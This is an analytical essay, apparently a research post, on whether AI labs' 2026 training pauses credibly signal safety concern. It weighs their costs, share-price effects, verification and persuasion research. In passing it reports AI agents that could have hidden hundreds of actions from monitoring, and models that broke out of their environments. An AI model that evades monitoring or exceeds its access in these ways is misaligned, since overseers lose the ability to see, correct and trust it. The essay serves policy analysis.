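Anthropic kept selling its existing models during the pretraining delay, so it did not lose six weeks of revenue. It may lose some growth, because its next model will reach customers later. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German investor article, gives revenue of $11.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and $17.0 billion for the third, an increase of $5.4 billion. If all growth depends on new models, a six-week delay would make every later increase in revenue arrive six weeks late. If revenue also kept growing by $5.4 billion a quarter, Anthropic's revenue would be about $2.5 billion lower in each affected quarter.

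More recent estimates suggest a smaller loss. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* cites an analyst who expected annualised revenue to rise from $81 billion at the end of October to $89.1 billion by December, which would put the loss at about $1.4 billion a quarter. Both loss estimates are probably too high, because existing models also attract new customers. Even $2.5 billion a quarter, or $10 billion a year, is less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's market value of about $1.4 trillion. The hold on releases could cost more, since it affects models that are closer to sale, but Anthropic has not said how much revenue it expects to lose.

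The wages of the transferred staff are small by comparison. If 150 people moved to safety and security for six weeks, they would do about 17 person-years of work, which would cost $17 million at a hypothetical $1 million per person per year. The greater loss is the capability research these people would otherwise have done. But some of their new work serves the company's commercial interests. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems, and better protection for model weights keeps competitors from stealing its most valuable property. Like the troop mobilisations that Slantchev studied, the transfers use up resources, in this case money and research time, but also strengthen the company's position.

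The cost of idle computing equipment is harder to estimate. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%* mentions commentary that puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure commitments at more than $900 billion, but it gives no payment schedule and does not state the share meant for the delayed run. If Anthropic paid $900 billion evenly over ten years and left a tenth of the capacity unused for six weeks, it would waste about $1 billion. The real figure may be much lower, because the company could use the chips to serve customers or to run post-training and smaller experiments.

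OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models does. OpenAI pays for this as long as the monitoring continues, so it is an instalment cost in Quek's terms. A permanent cost like this could eventually exceed that of a two-week pause, although it attracts less attention.

### The share-price rise

On 30 November, the day Anthropic announced the delay, its shares rose by 15.9 per cent to $106.45. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* puts the gain in market value at about $190 billion. People had expected a pause to lower a company's value. In a comment on the fictional report *Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History*, Thomas Kwa had imagined the company losing perhaps $2 billion of its valuation a day. If investors really rewarded the delay with a sum many times its cost, the delay would be a poor signal.

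The price rise does not show this, because several other things happened on the same day. MSCI, a firm whose stock indexes many funds copy, added Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading, so those funds had to buy the shares. There was also speculation about strong November revenue, and there were reports of a coming announcement on encryption. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), another German investor article, notes that cybersecurity shares also rose sharply, with gains of 11.8 per cent for Cloudflare and 10.1 per cent for Palo Alto Networks, and concludes that nobody can prove Amodei's essay caused the rally. MarketBeat classed the delay as negative for the shares, and the index change and revenue outlook as positive.

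Economists usually approach this problem with an event study, which compares a share's price movement on the day of some news with the movement they would expect from the wider market and the share's own history. Anthropic's shares had barely a week of history. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November, fell to $73.85 on 25 November, and recovered to $91.88 by the close on 27 November, so before the announcement they had already risen 24 per cent from their low. They kept rising and reached a record $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*.

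The timing within the day is another reason for caution about attributing the whole rise to the essay. The shares opened at $96.71, about 5 per cent above the previous close, and rose another 10 per cent before the market closed. If the essay was out before trading began, as a time stamp on Lotz's report suggests, investors had the news when they set the opening price. The later, larger part of the rise then needs another explanation, although some investors may have taken hours to digest a long essay.

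Even if the essay did raise Anthropic's value, the delay itself could still have had a cost. Investors were reacting to everything in the essay, including proposals for laws that would bind Anthropic's competitors, which some critics regard as an attempt to build a regulatory moat. For example, the delay could have lowered the company's value by $10 billion while the rest of the essay raised it by more. However, a company considering the same approach would care about the combined effect.

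### Whether the training run would have started anyway

A reader of StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, asked whether the delay might be safety-washing, meaning an ordinary business decision presented as a safety measure. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and be moving its computers to post-training, as it would have done anyway. In that case, the next pretraining run would not have started in November even without the safety concerns, and the delay would have cost almost nothing.

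Amodei said the run had moved from November to January, but he announced this on the last day of November, and the essay's readers had no earlier public schedule to compare it with. Another reader, Jacob Young, replied that someone would blow the whistle if Anthropic were using the statement as cover for racing ahead. That is a fair argument against outright fraud, and since Anthropic is now a listed company, shareholders could also sue over a false statement about its training schedule. The argument is weaker against mild exaggeration. A run planned for November might well have slipped to mid-December for technical reasons, and few employees would risk their careers to report that only part of a six-week delay was due to safety.

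### What outsiders could check

To verify a delay, outsiders would need to know what the company had planned as well as what it did. The table lists evidence that could support each part of Anthropic's account.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The run was due to begin in November | Plans, budgets and chip reservations dated before the decision |
| No comparable run began before January | Records of the jobs on all the company's large computing clusters, including rented ones |
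| Staff and chips moved to safety work | The same records, with staff interviews |
| The safety work was finished before the run began | Conditions written in advance, and tests by outsiders |

Most of this evidence is inside the company. Someone watching a data centre from outside might estimate how much power it uses, but couldn't tell whether that power was being used to pretrain a new model or to answer customers' questions. An embedded evaluator, an independent assessor with access close to that of an employee, could tell. METR's review of Anthropic's pace of development shows that such a check is feasible, since it drew on internal data and staff interviews. But in a post on Amodei's essay, Mowshowitz wrote that the labs had not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

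OpenAI's autumn pause shows what outsiders miss without such access. Training resumed on 1 October, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the company's announcement to 23 October. For about three weeks, people who relied on its public statements may have thought the pause was still on. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

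Verification is an even greater concern in proposals for a multilateral pause. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to limit the scale of AI training. They make verification central to it because the parties do not trust each other. A company that pauses alone can invite inspectors without waiting for a treaty. It has good reason to do so if it wants the pause to work as a signal, because observers will discount a cost they can't confirm.

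Observers also need to be able to check whether a company has met its conditions for restarting. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, who co-wrote the CSET report on costly signals, responded to the August pause by arguing that labs should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than delay for a fixed period. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, which leaves the company to judge its own work. In April, Anthropic set strict exit criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its normal work. If it published similar criteria for the new model and let an outside evaluator confirm that it had met them, observers could check whether the safety work was finished when pretraining began.

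## Why warnings against the speaker's own interest persuade

Most people who hear that a lab has paused will never see its training records. They will question the lab's motives, as they would with anyone trying to persuade them. Psychologists and political scientists have studied how people judge the motives of speakers who say something surprising and of advocates who follow their own advice.

### How listeners discount a speaker's motives

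A listener may think a speaker is making a claim because it is true or because it serves the speaker's interests. If self-interest is enough to explain the claim, the listener has less reason to believe it. A psychology textbook from Lumen Learning gives the examples of an expert witness paid by one side's lawyers and a celebrity paid to endorse a product. When speakers argue against their own interest, self-interest doesn't explain the claim, so the listener is more likely to conclude that they mean what they say.

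Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested whether speakers are more persuasive when they argue against their own interest in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966). They gave students a newspaper interview in which either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor argued that prosecutors should have more power or less. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for less, which would have suited him. When he argued for more, he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor. He didn't have to give anything up to be persuasive, because the students knew which position would have suited a criminal.

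In *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978), Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished two reasons for discounting a speaker. Listeners may suspect knowledge bias, meaning the speaker's background has slanted their view of the facts, or reporting bias, meaning the speaker knows the facts but shades them to please an audience. Participants read a political speech that put the environment ahead of business interests. They found it more persuasive, and the speaker less biased, if they had learned that he had a pro-business background or was addressing a pro-business audience.

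A costly pause mainly counters the suspicion of reporting bias. It can't rule out knowledge bias in a company whose founders feared AI before they had trained any models. If Anthropic stopped AI development entirely, it would be acting against its commercial interest but in line with what many people already assume its leaders believe. A stop by a company whose leaders had always dismissed the danger would be surprising given both its commercial interest and its leaders' views.

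### Why a biased adviser can be useful

A rational listener would also discount in this way. Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, modelled a rational decision maker who must rely on imperfect advice. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's model to foreign policy. She argued that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts a leader to a policy's harmful consequences in a way that a neutral adviser's recommendation cannot.

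A hypothetical example shows why. An official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new technology is dangerous, and asks an adviser. A neutral adviser warns her 80 per cent of the time if it is dangerous and 20 per cent of the time if it is safe. For an adviser who wants the technology approved, those figures are 40 and 5 per cent. For one who gains from alarm, they are 95 and 60 per cent. The table gives her estimate of the danger after she hears from each adviser.

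| Adviser | After a warning | After reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 6% |
| Wants approval | 67% | 14% |
| Gains from alarm | 28% | 3% |

A warning is most convincing when it comes from the adviser who wants approval, although that adviser's reassurance is the least useful. If the official will restrict the technology only when she thinks the chance of danger is above 60 per cent, the adviser who wants approval can change her decision but the neutral adviser never can. Calvert similarly concluded that a rational decision maker should sometimes seek advice from sources that share her leanings. An official inclined to let AI companies build freely may therefore have good reason to give more weight to a warning from one of those companies than to one from a university or a campaign group.

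### Newspapers and politicians who break ranks

Newspaper endorsements test this reasoning outside the laboratory. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, studied the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004 using daily surveys of voters. Their sample had 32,014 people, about 12 per cent of whom answered after their newspaper published its endorsement. The researchers estimated each newspaper's probability of endorsing the Democrat, given its owner and its readers' earlier preferences. For 2000, the estimated probability was 90 per cent for the New York Times and 17 per cent for the Dallas Morning News. They then compared the voting intentions of each newspaper's readers before and after the endorsement.

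Expected endorsements had little effect. The New York Times's endorsement of Al Gore and the Dallas Morning News's endorsement of George W. Bush each won over less than 1 per cent of readers, while surprising endorsements by the Denver Post and the Chicago Sun-Times each won over about 3 per cent. When the researchers treated all endorsements as equally credible, the average effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

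In one model of newspaper endorsements, the weight of an endorsement is inversely proportional to how likely readers thought it was. If readers think a newspaper is 90 per cent likely to endorse the Democrat, an endorsement of the Republican should move them nine times as far as an endorsement of the Democrat. By the same arithmetic, if people thought a lab was 90 per cent likely to issue a warning about its next AI model, the warning would move them only a ninth as far as its absence would.

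Knight and Chiang considered whether strongly partisan newspapers have few readers left to persuade. The effect of credibility was stronger when they looked only at politically moderate readers, which counts against that explanation. Other checks gave weaker results. The effect was significant only at the 10 per cent level once they allowed for a separate trend among each newspaper's readers, and it was not significant when they estimated a newspaper's leaning from everyone in its area instead of its readers. When they estimated the two elections separately, only the effect for 2004 was distinguishable from zero, so the 3 per cent figures for 2000 are rough.

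Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, ran a survey experiment that showed people corrections of false claims about the scientific consensus on climate change and varied who made the correction. Republican politicians who spoke against their party's usual position were the most effective. According to UConn Today, the University of Connecticut's news service, they persuaded people more than scientists did. Scientists know more about the climate, but people expect them to defend the consensus.

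*Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (2018) suggests that Republicans who affirm climate science may be persuasive because members of their party rarely do so and may suffer for it, and because rejecting the party line may attract extra attention. It cites Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who called for action on climate change and lost his party's primary in 2010. Another possible explanation is that Republican readers trust a fellow Republican more than an outsider, whatever the politician's interests are. An AI company has no comparable bond with most of its audience. Inglis's defeat also shows that speakers can suffer serious losses without persuading the people whose support they need.

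### Advocates who act on their own advice

In these studies the speakers only said something surprising. A company that pauses also does something, and a separate theory explains how actions make beliefs more persuasive. Henrich (2007), in *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation, and religion*, tried to explain why extravagant acts such as animal sacrifice and martyrdom influence what other people believe. He argued that people have evolved to pay attention to whether others act as if they believe what they say. Researchers now call such acts credibility-enhancing displays.

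The standard example is a person who says that a wild mushroom is safe to eat. If the speaker then eats one, others have much better evidence that the speaker believes it. A sincere speaker gives up nothing by eating the mushroom, but the act is still convincing because it would be dangerous for someone who thought the mushroom was poisonous. A lab that warns of danger is instead like a person who refuses the mushroom. Refusing is convincing only if the person is hungry, so onlookers have to believe that the lab badly wanted to build the next model.

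Bollinger, Gillingham and colleagues (2018), in *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods*, tested the theory on a programme promoting home solar panels in 58 American towns. Volunteers in each town encouraged their neighbours to install panels through the programme. Volunteers who had done so themselves recruited 62.8 per cent more residents than those who had not.

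The size of this effect is uncertain. In a near-final draft of the same study, Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues put it at 38 per cent across 56 towns and estimated 19 extra installations per town, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4 to 34. Volunteers who installed panels may have been more enthusiastic campaigners, so the researchers made a second estimate based on whether volunteers' roofs were suitable for panels. Shade on a roof affects whether its owner installs panels but probably not how hard the owner campaigns. This estimate was 27 extra installations, so enthusiasm alone is unlikely to explain the result.

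Three online experiments, with 1,805 participants in total, tested why the volunteers' actions mattered. In the first, 200 people read about a volunteer who either had or had not installed panels, then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to install panels themselves. The average rating was 5.06 if the volunteer had installed panels and 3.97 if not, a difference of 0.75 standard deviations. The third, with 1,206 people and four less common behaviours, such as buying only used goods, found a smaller effect of 0.33 standard deviations.

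The second experiment is the most relevant to a pause. Its 399 participants also learned what the volunteer had said about solar panels in a private conversation. The effect of installing panels shrank to 0.25 standard deviations, and the private opinion mattered far more. A volunteer who had not installed panels but privately praised them was rated 4.89 on average, while one who had installed them but privately thought them useless was rated 2.46. People had been using the action to infer what the volunteer believed, and they relied on it much less once they knew the private opinion.

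Leaked messages or testimony from a lab's staff could therefore outweigh the pause itself. If executives were privately telling investors that the next model was late anyway, the public would probably believe the private version. Internal records of real alarm could make the lab more convincing even if it had given up relatively little.

### From credibility to support for a policy

The solar campaign asked residents to copy the volunteer, whereas a lab that pauses wants the public to support rules. *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2019) came closer to testing that kind of request. In the study, 3,646 Americans read about a leading climate researcher who gave a talk and recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. When an audience member asked about the researcher's home, he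 described either a modest house with a low energy bill or a large house with a high one.

His answer had a large effect on his credibility, which averaged 0.51 with the modest house and 0.07 with the large one, on a scale from −1 to 1. This closely matched the team's 2016 study, which found 0.55 and 0.00. The effect on support for his policy was much smaller, about 0.2 points on a five-point scale for five of the six policies. For renewable energy, which was already popular, the effect was 0.07 points and could easily be chance. Relative to the length of each scale, credibility moved by 22 per cent and policy support by about 5 per cent.

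Even the effect on credibility may partly reflect how it was measured. One of the six statements used to measure it was that the researcher's behaviour was consistent with his advice, which is close to what the story had just told participants. The participants were also unusually liberal, and the study did not measure whether their opinions lasted or led to political action.

The study compared a researcher who followed his own advice with one who ignored it, but had no version that said nothing about his behavior at home. It therefore can't separate a reward for consistency from a penalty for hypocrisy. Labs that warn of catastrophe while they build stronger models may already face that penalty. If so, a pause could make their existing warnings more believable without telling the public anything new.

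A second experiment, with 1,772 participants, suggests that people can gain credibility by changing their behaviour late. Researchers who used to fly often or use a lot of energy at home, but had since cut back, were about as credible as those with a small carbon footprint in the earlier study, even if they had only partly reformed. So a lab's years of racing would not necessarily ruin the effect of pausing. However, a climate scientist who insulates a house has fewer obvious ulterior motives than a company that changes its release schedule.

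People may also misjudge how much an advocate has given up. Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect*, an article about this research, reports that participants reacted more to home energy use than to flying, even though flying contributed much more to a researcher's footprint. Similarly, the public might respond more to losing a familiar chatbot than to a delay in pretraining, even if the company gave up more by delaying.

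### What carries over to a company

The students who read the criminal's interview all knew what a criminal would want from the courts. People disagree about whether an AI company would gain or lose from strict rules, and a warning may also impress customers with how powerful its models are. In the example of the official and her advisers, a warning raises her estimate from 20 to 67 per cent if she thinks the adviser wants approval, but only to 28 per cent if she thinks the adviser gains from alarm. Two officials who start with the same estimate but assume different motives could therefore reach very different estimates after hearing the same company's warning.

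Some listeners might even become less worried. Negative information about a candidate sometimes strengthens a voter's good opinion, and *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) argues that this need not be irrational. A voter who suspects that a source is biased may have good reason not to take its message at face value, and the same could be true of someone who distrusts AI companies.

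Most of these studies also concern individuals who bear the cost of their own choices. The solar volunteers, for example, installed panels on their own roofs. When a company pauses, its executives decide, but its shareholders bear much of the cost and many of its employees may disagree. A researcher who resigned and gave up valuable shares to warn the public would be more like the people in the experiments, but might know less than the company about its latest models.

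Officials may care less than the public about who is speaking. In an experiment reported in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980), participants who expected to discuss a message's topic later changed their opinions more after reading six arguments than after reading two, and whether they liked the person making the arguments made no difference. Officials who will have to defend a decision are in a similar position. The comparison is loose because likeability isn't the same as sincerity, but it fits sympathetic readers' complaint about the fictional pause that the company had offered no evidence.

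Greater credibility doesn't always help, even with less involved listeners. In *The persuasive effects of source credibility*, Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt (1978) found that a highly credible source could be more persuasive than a less credible one, equally persuasive, or less persuasive. Their results suggested that this depends partly on what listeners already thought. A pause that impresses undecided people may therefore have little effect on those who already agree with the company.

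The advantage may also fade. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, found that people at first discounted material from untrustworthy sources but later tended to forget the source and accept the material. If people remember warnings about AI in the same way, the credibility a lab gains by pausing would matter most in the first weeks, while legislation can take years.

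Partisan conflict could make a pause less persuasive. *Partisanship, Politicization, and Climate Change* reports an experiment in which a statement of the scientific consensus had less effect on nearly all partisans when they also read a message that politicised the science. A pause that one party praised and the other attacked could lose influence in the same way, even if both parties agreed that it had cost the company a great deal.

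## Why a pause may be read as hype, defeat or self-interest

People who distrust AI companies can explain a pause without assuming that the company believes its technology is dangerous. The company may be advertising the power of its models, hiding that it is falling behind, seeking rules that burden its competitors, or repairing its image after an accident. Observers can compare these explanations with the record, because they differ on when a company would pause and what it would give up. Several may be true at once, and the company may also sincerely fear its own technology.

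### Advertising the model's power

A company that pauses for publicity can be expected to describe its model's abilities vividly, leave outsiders no easy way to check them, and launch a product or raise money soon afterwards. OpenAI faced accusations of seeking publicity in 2019 over GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage in fairly convincing prose. Amodei, then at OpenAI, led the research team that built it.

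When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only a much smaller version of the model because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right. Newspapers reported that OpenAI had built an AI that might be too dangerous to release. Many researchers scoffed. Anima Anandkumar, who then directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping the model, spreading fear and stopping others from reproducing the work. Yoav Goldberg, a computational linguist, joked that his lab had also made a breakthrough but would publish its usual papers instead, for fear that the breakthrough might fall into the wrong hands.

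OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released its own full model in November and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. In the meantime it had set up a profit-making arm, in which Microsoft invested $1 billion.

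This record fits the advertising explanation, but also an honest mistake or a successful precaution. The lack of misuse may mean that the model was too weak to do much harm, or that the nine-month delay gave people time to prepare. OpenAI earned nothing from language models in 2019, so it gave up little by holding one back, and the delay revealed little about what it believed. The episode still makes later warnings less credible. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about Anthropic's November delay, begins its list of alarms it considers self-serving with GPT-2.

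The blogger relies mainly on timing, claiming that every alarm in 2026 came close to a product launch or a financing event. Amodei published his first essay on pacing AI on 12 September 2026, ten days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and his second on 30 November, eleven days after the company's stock-market listing. But Anthropic has so many launches and financing events that nearly any date would look suspicious. Between the two essays, it also filed its prospectus on 26 October and released two models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Of the 80 days from 12 September to 30 November, 75 were within two weeks of a release, the filing or the listing.

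As Tech Trenches points out, Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". The blogger complains that Anthropic presented the delay as a risk before the listing and as leadership after it. The complaint is fair, but a company that invented a delay for publicity would be unlikely to disclose it first in the risk factors of a prospectus, where a false statement can lead to lawsuits. Investors could have known about the delay for five weeks before the share price rose on 30 November, which is another reason to doubt that the delay caused the rise.

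A company might consider a modest sacrifice worthwhile for the publicity alone, because warnings that require no sacrifice have not worked well as publicity. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that critics accused the signatories of virtue signalling, and of asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop by itself. Defenders of a pause can reply that a company that wanted only publicity could have got it with less sacrifice, but the criticism of the statement weakens that argument.

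A pause can also bring a company more than publicity. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that customers and the media sometimes respond similarly. The reply that a pause is too expensive to be self-interested is therefore convincing for a long stop, which would cost far more than a good reputation brings in, but weak for a six-week delay.

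### Losing the race or running short of chips

A company that has fallen behind loses less by stopping, and it gains if its rivals agree to stop too. It can also pass off a failed model or a shortage of chips as caution. When AI safety writers proposed that a lab close to show it was serious, one reader predicted that many people would say the company was making excuses because it knew it couldn't win.

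A reader could easily conclude from OpenAI's statements in September 2026 that the company was presenting a shortage of computing capacity as a safety measure. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Sam Altman had told staff OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with other labs. It also reported that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because its Astra models were straining its computing capacity.

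The order of events doesn't support that conclusion. OpenAI had restarted its largest training run on 28 August, two weeks before the article, and its 11-day training stop didn't begin until around 20 September. If it had wanted to free chips for customers, it would probably have cut training before turning subscribers away. High demand for its newest models is also an unlikely sign of defeat. Outsiders could check whether OpenAI reopened subscriptions once training stopped, but a reopening would prove little, because a company that paused sincerely would also use its idle chips.

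BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* ("OpenAI announced a pause in the AI race, but experts did not believe it", 2026) reports that experts doubted the company would give its competitors time to catch up and thought the decision might be partly public relations. Coverage in the same month therefore suggested both that OpenAI lacked the resources to carry on and that it was too competitive to stop, and a sceptic who accepts whichever explanation suits the latest news can't learn anything from a pause.

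It is harder to accuse Anthropic of giving up a lost race. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei called for slower development, his company was winning, preparing to list its shares, and talking about a potential market of $30 trillion. But a leading lab has its own reason to want a general slowdown, since a rule that slows all labs equally keeps it in front.

### Rules that burden competitors

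David Sacks, an investor who advised the White House on AI in 2025, has made the charge of self-interest most forcefully. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), which is sympathetic to him, traces his criticism. On the *All-In* podcast in May 2025, he said that Anthropic took concerns that could be legitimate and presented the most sensational version to grab headlines. In October 2025 he accused it of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that companies come to control the rules meant to restrain them.

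In August 2026 Sacks attacked a proposal for a body that would test models before release. He said both Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal. He called the body a "DMV for AI", after the American motor vehicle offices known for their queues, and predicted that models would wait for approval while China moved ahead.

Anthropic had not announced any pause in training when Sacks made these remarks, so they can't show how he would respond to one. But in the podcast he accepted that AI might escape human control, and objected that there was no evidence for the level of alarm. A pause without new evidence would not answer that objection. *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026) describes President Trump as taking a similar position, largely dismissing concerns about AI as fearmongering.

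Critics again accused Anthropic of self-interest within hours of its 30 November announcement of a six-week delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who argued that regulation for labs that can afford armies of lawyers lets established firms write the rules and shut others out. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces a parody in which Amodei recalls an earlier essay called "We Must Regulate My Competition". These few hostile reactions show that the delay didn't protect Anthropic from the charge, though they can't show what most people thought. Anthropic made the charge more likely by announcing the delay in an essay mostly about legislation.

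If Anthropic wanted regulation to shield it from competitors, it would have reason to favour requirements with a high fixed cost. Suppose testing and evaluators cost every frontier developer $100 million a year. That would be about 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue of $81 billion in October, but 10 per cent of the revenue of a challenger with $1 billion. Anthropic would also have reason to want federal law to override stricter state laws, and to want protection from lawsuits for companies that comply.

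The evidence on these points is mixed. In October, the press obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the draft stronger than a competing bill in some ways and weaker in others, and thought it overrode so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

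Anthropic said within days that it would revise that part. In the November essay, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wanted federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas and opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Both positions are at odds with trying to shut out competitors, but Anthropic took the first publicly only after the draft had leaked.

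In August, after the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on *All-In*, Amodei wrote that the company tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He also said that many of the rules Anthropic has backed exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). These exemptions protect small start-ups but not a well-funded challenger about to reach the frontier, which would face the same requirements as Anthropic with much less money to meet them.

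Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period before a lab uses a new model to help build later ones. This is a better example of a rule that binds its proposer. The more a lab's models contribute to its research, the more the wait would slow it. METR estimated that Anthropic's own use of AI probably accounted for around 80 per cent of its recent speed-up, so Anthropic would be among the companies slowed most.

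The leading lab could also lose ground to rivals, depending on which models the wait covers. If it covers only models that advance the frontier, followers can keep working and catch up. If it covers any model that improves on a lab's own previous one, every lab slows down and the leader stays ahead. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version covers models that advance the frontier, which counts in its favour.

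Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, replies differently that a rule can favour large firms and still be justified. Restaurant chains probably find it easier than small restaurants to comply with food safety rules, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. This is a good argument for judging a proposed law on its merits, but it doesn't support the signalling argument. Officials who already think a rule is good don't need a pause to persuade them, and the rest will still wonder why the company wants the rule.

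### Repairing a damaged image

A company that pauses to repair its image would be expected to do so soon after bad news, focus on the fault that caused it, and resume once attention has moved on. KTVU lists several such stories from 2026. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their models. Meta disclosed one on 5 August, and Google disclosed three on 18 September after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.

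The pauses OpenAI and Anthropic announced in August fit this pattern, as does OpenAI's September stop. But a company often has to do the same work to repair its image as to fix a fault, so the pattern can't show which it cared about. Bad news also doesn't force a company to stop. Freedom Bunker notes that Google introduced four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, within two months of disclosing its own break-ins.

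Anthropic had an image problem when it delayed its model in November, though not one caused by an accident. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes a break between the company and the AI safety community. Several prominent researchers had turned against Anthropic. In mid-November a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that it was not a safe lab, and on 19 November more than 100 protesters gathered outside its offices. A delay on safety grounds would be a natural way to win these critics back.

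Anthropic had disclosed the delay in its prospectus by 26 October, so the coalition's statement and the protest can't have caused it, though they may have influenced how prominently Amodei announced it a month later. Some of the criticism came before the prospectus. In September, Jacob Coxon, a former employee, accused the labs of racing recklessly towards superintelligence.

### Telling the explanations apart

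An observation helps distinguish two explanations if it is likely under one and unlikely under the other. The table lists five observations that would be evidence that a pause is sincere, along with the explanations each one weakens and the doubts it leaves.

| Observation | Explanation it weakens most | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The company pauses while in the lead | Defeat | A leader gains from rules that preserve the current order |
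| It gives up customers or time that rivals can take | Advertising and image repair | A small loss may be a fair price for good publicity |
| It asks for rules that bind itself first | Burdening competitors | The rules may still weigh more heavily on smaller rivals |
| Outsiders confirm the pause and the reason for it | All four | Observers may not trust the outsiders |
| It launches no product soon afterwards | Advertising | A company whose model failed has nothing to launch |

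A company needs to pass several of these tests, because ruling out one cynical explanation makes the other cynical explanations more likely as well as sincerity. Suppose an observer gives sincerity and each of four cynical explanations a 20 per cent chance, and treats them as mutually exclusive. If she rules out defeat, sincerity and the three remaining explanations each rise to only 25 per cent. Sincerity rises to 33 per cent if she also rules out advertising, and to 50 per cent if she rules out a third explanation.

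Independent confirmation is the most valuable of the five because it can also show whether the danger is real. The others can at best show that the company means what it says, which would not persuade some sceptics. The Internet Governance Project (2026), for example, has published research disputing that self-improving software will lead to an all-powerful AI. It could accept that Anthropic was sincere and still see no reason for a pause.

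Outside confirmation of a pause will persuade people only if they trust whoever provides it. An article in Hot Air claims that Anthropic, its backers and the AI safety field are so closely tied that outside auditors would be the company's associates. The article also makes personal allegations that would need separate evidence. A company can easily avoid the doubt about auditors by inviting at least one assessor whom its critics respect.

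### How the 2026 pauses score

| Test | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, August | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the lead | Unclear | Unclear | Probably passed | Probably passed |
| Gave up something rivals could take | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Asked for rules that bind itself first | Internal rules only | Internal rules only | Internal rules only | Partly |
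| Independent confirmation | Of the break-in, not the pause | None | None | None |
| No launch soon afterwards | Failed | Partly | Failed | Too early to tell |

No pause passes more than one test clearly. The August pauses do worst on launches. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, about two weeks after announcing its pause, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at about the time it described its own. After the September stop, OpenAI made a real sacrifice by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. But Mowshowitz was already discussing its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *AI #197* by early December, so OpenAI seems to have gone about two months without a new flagship.

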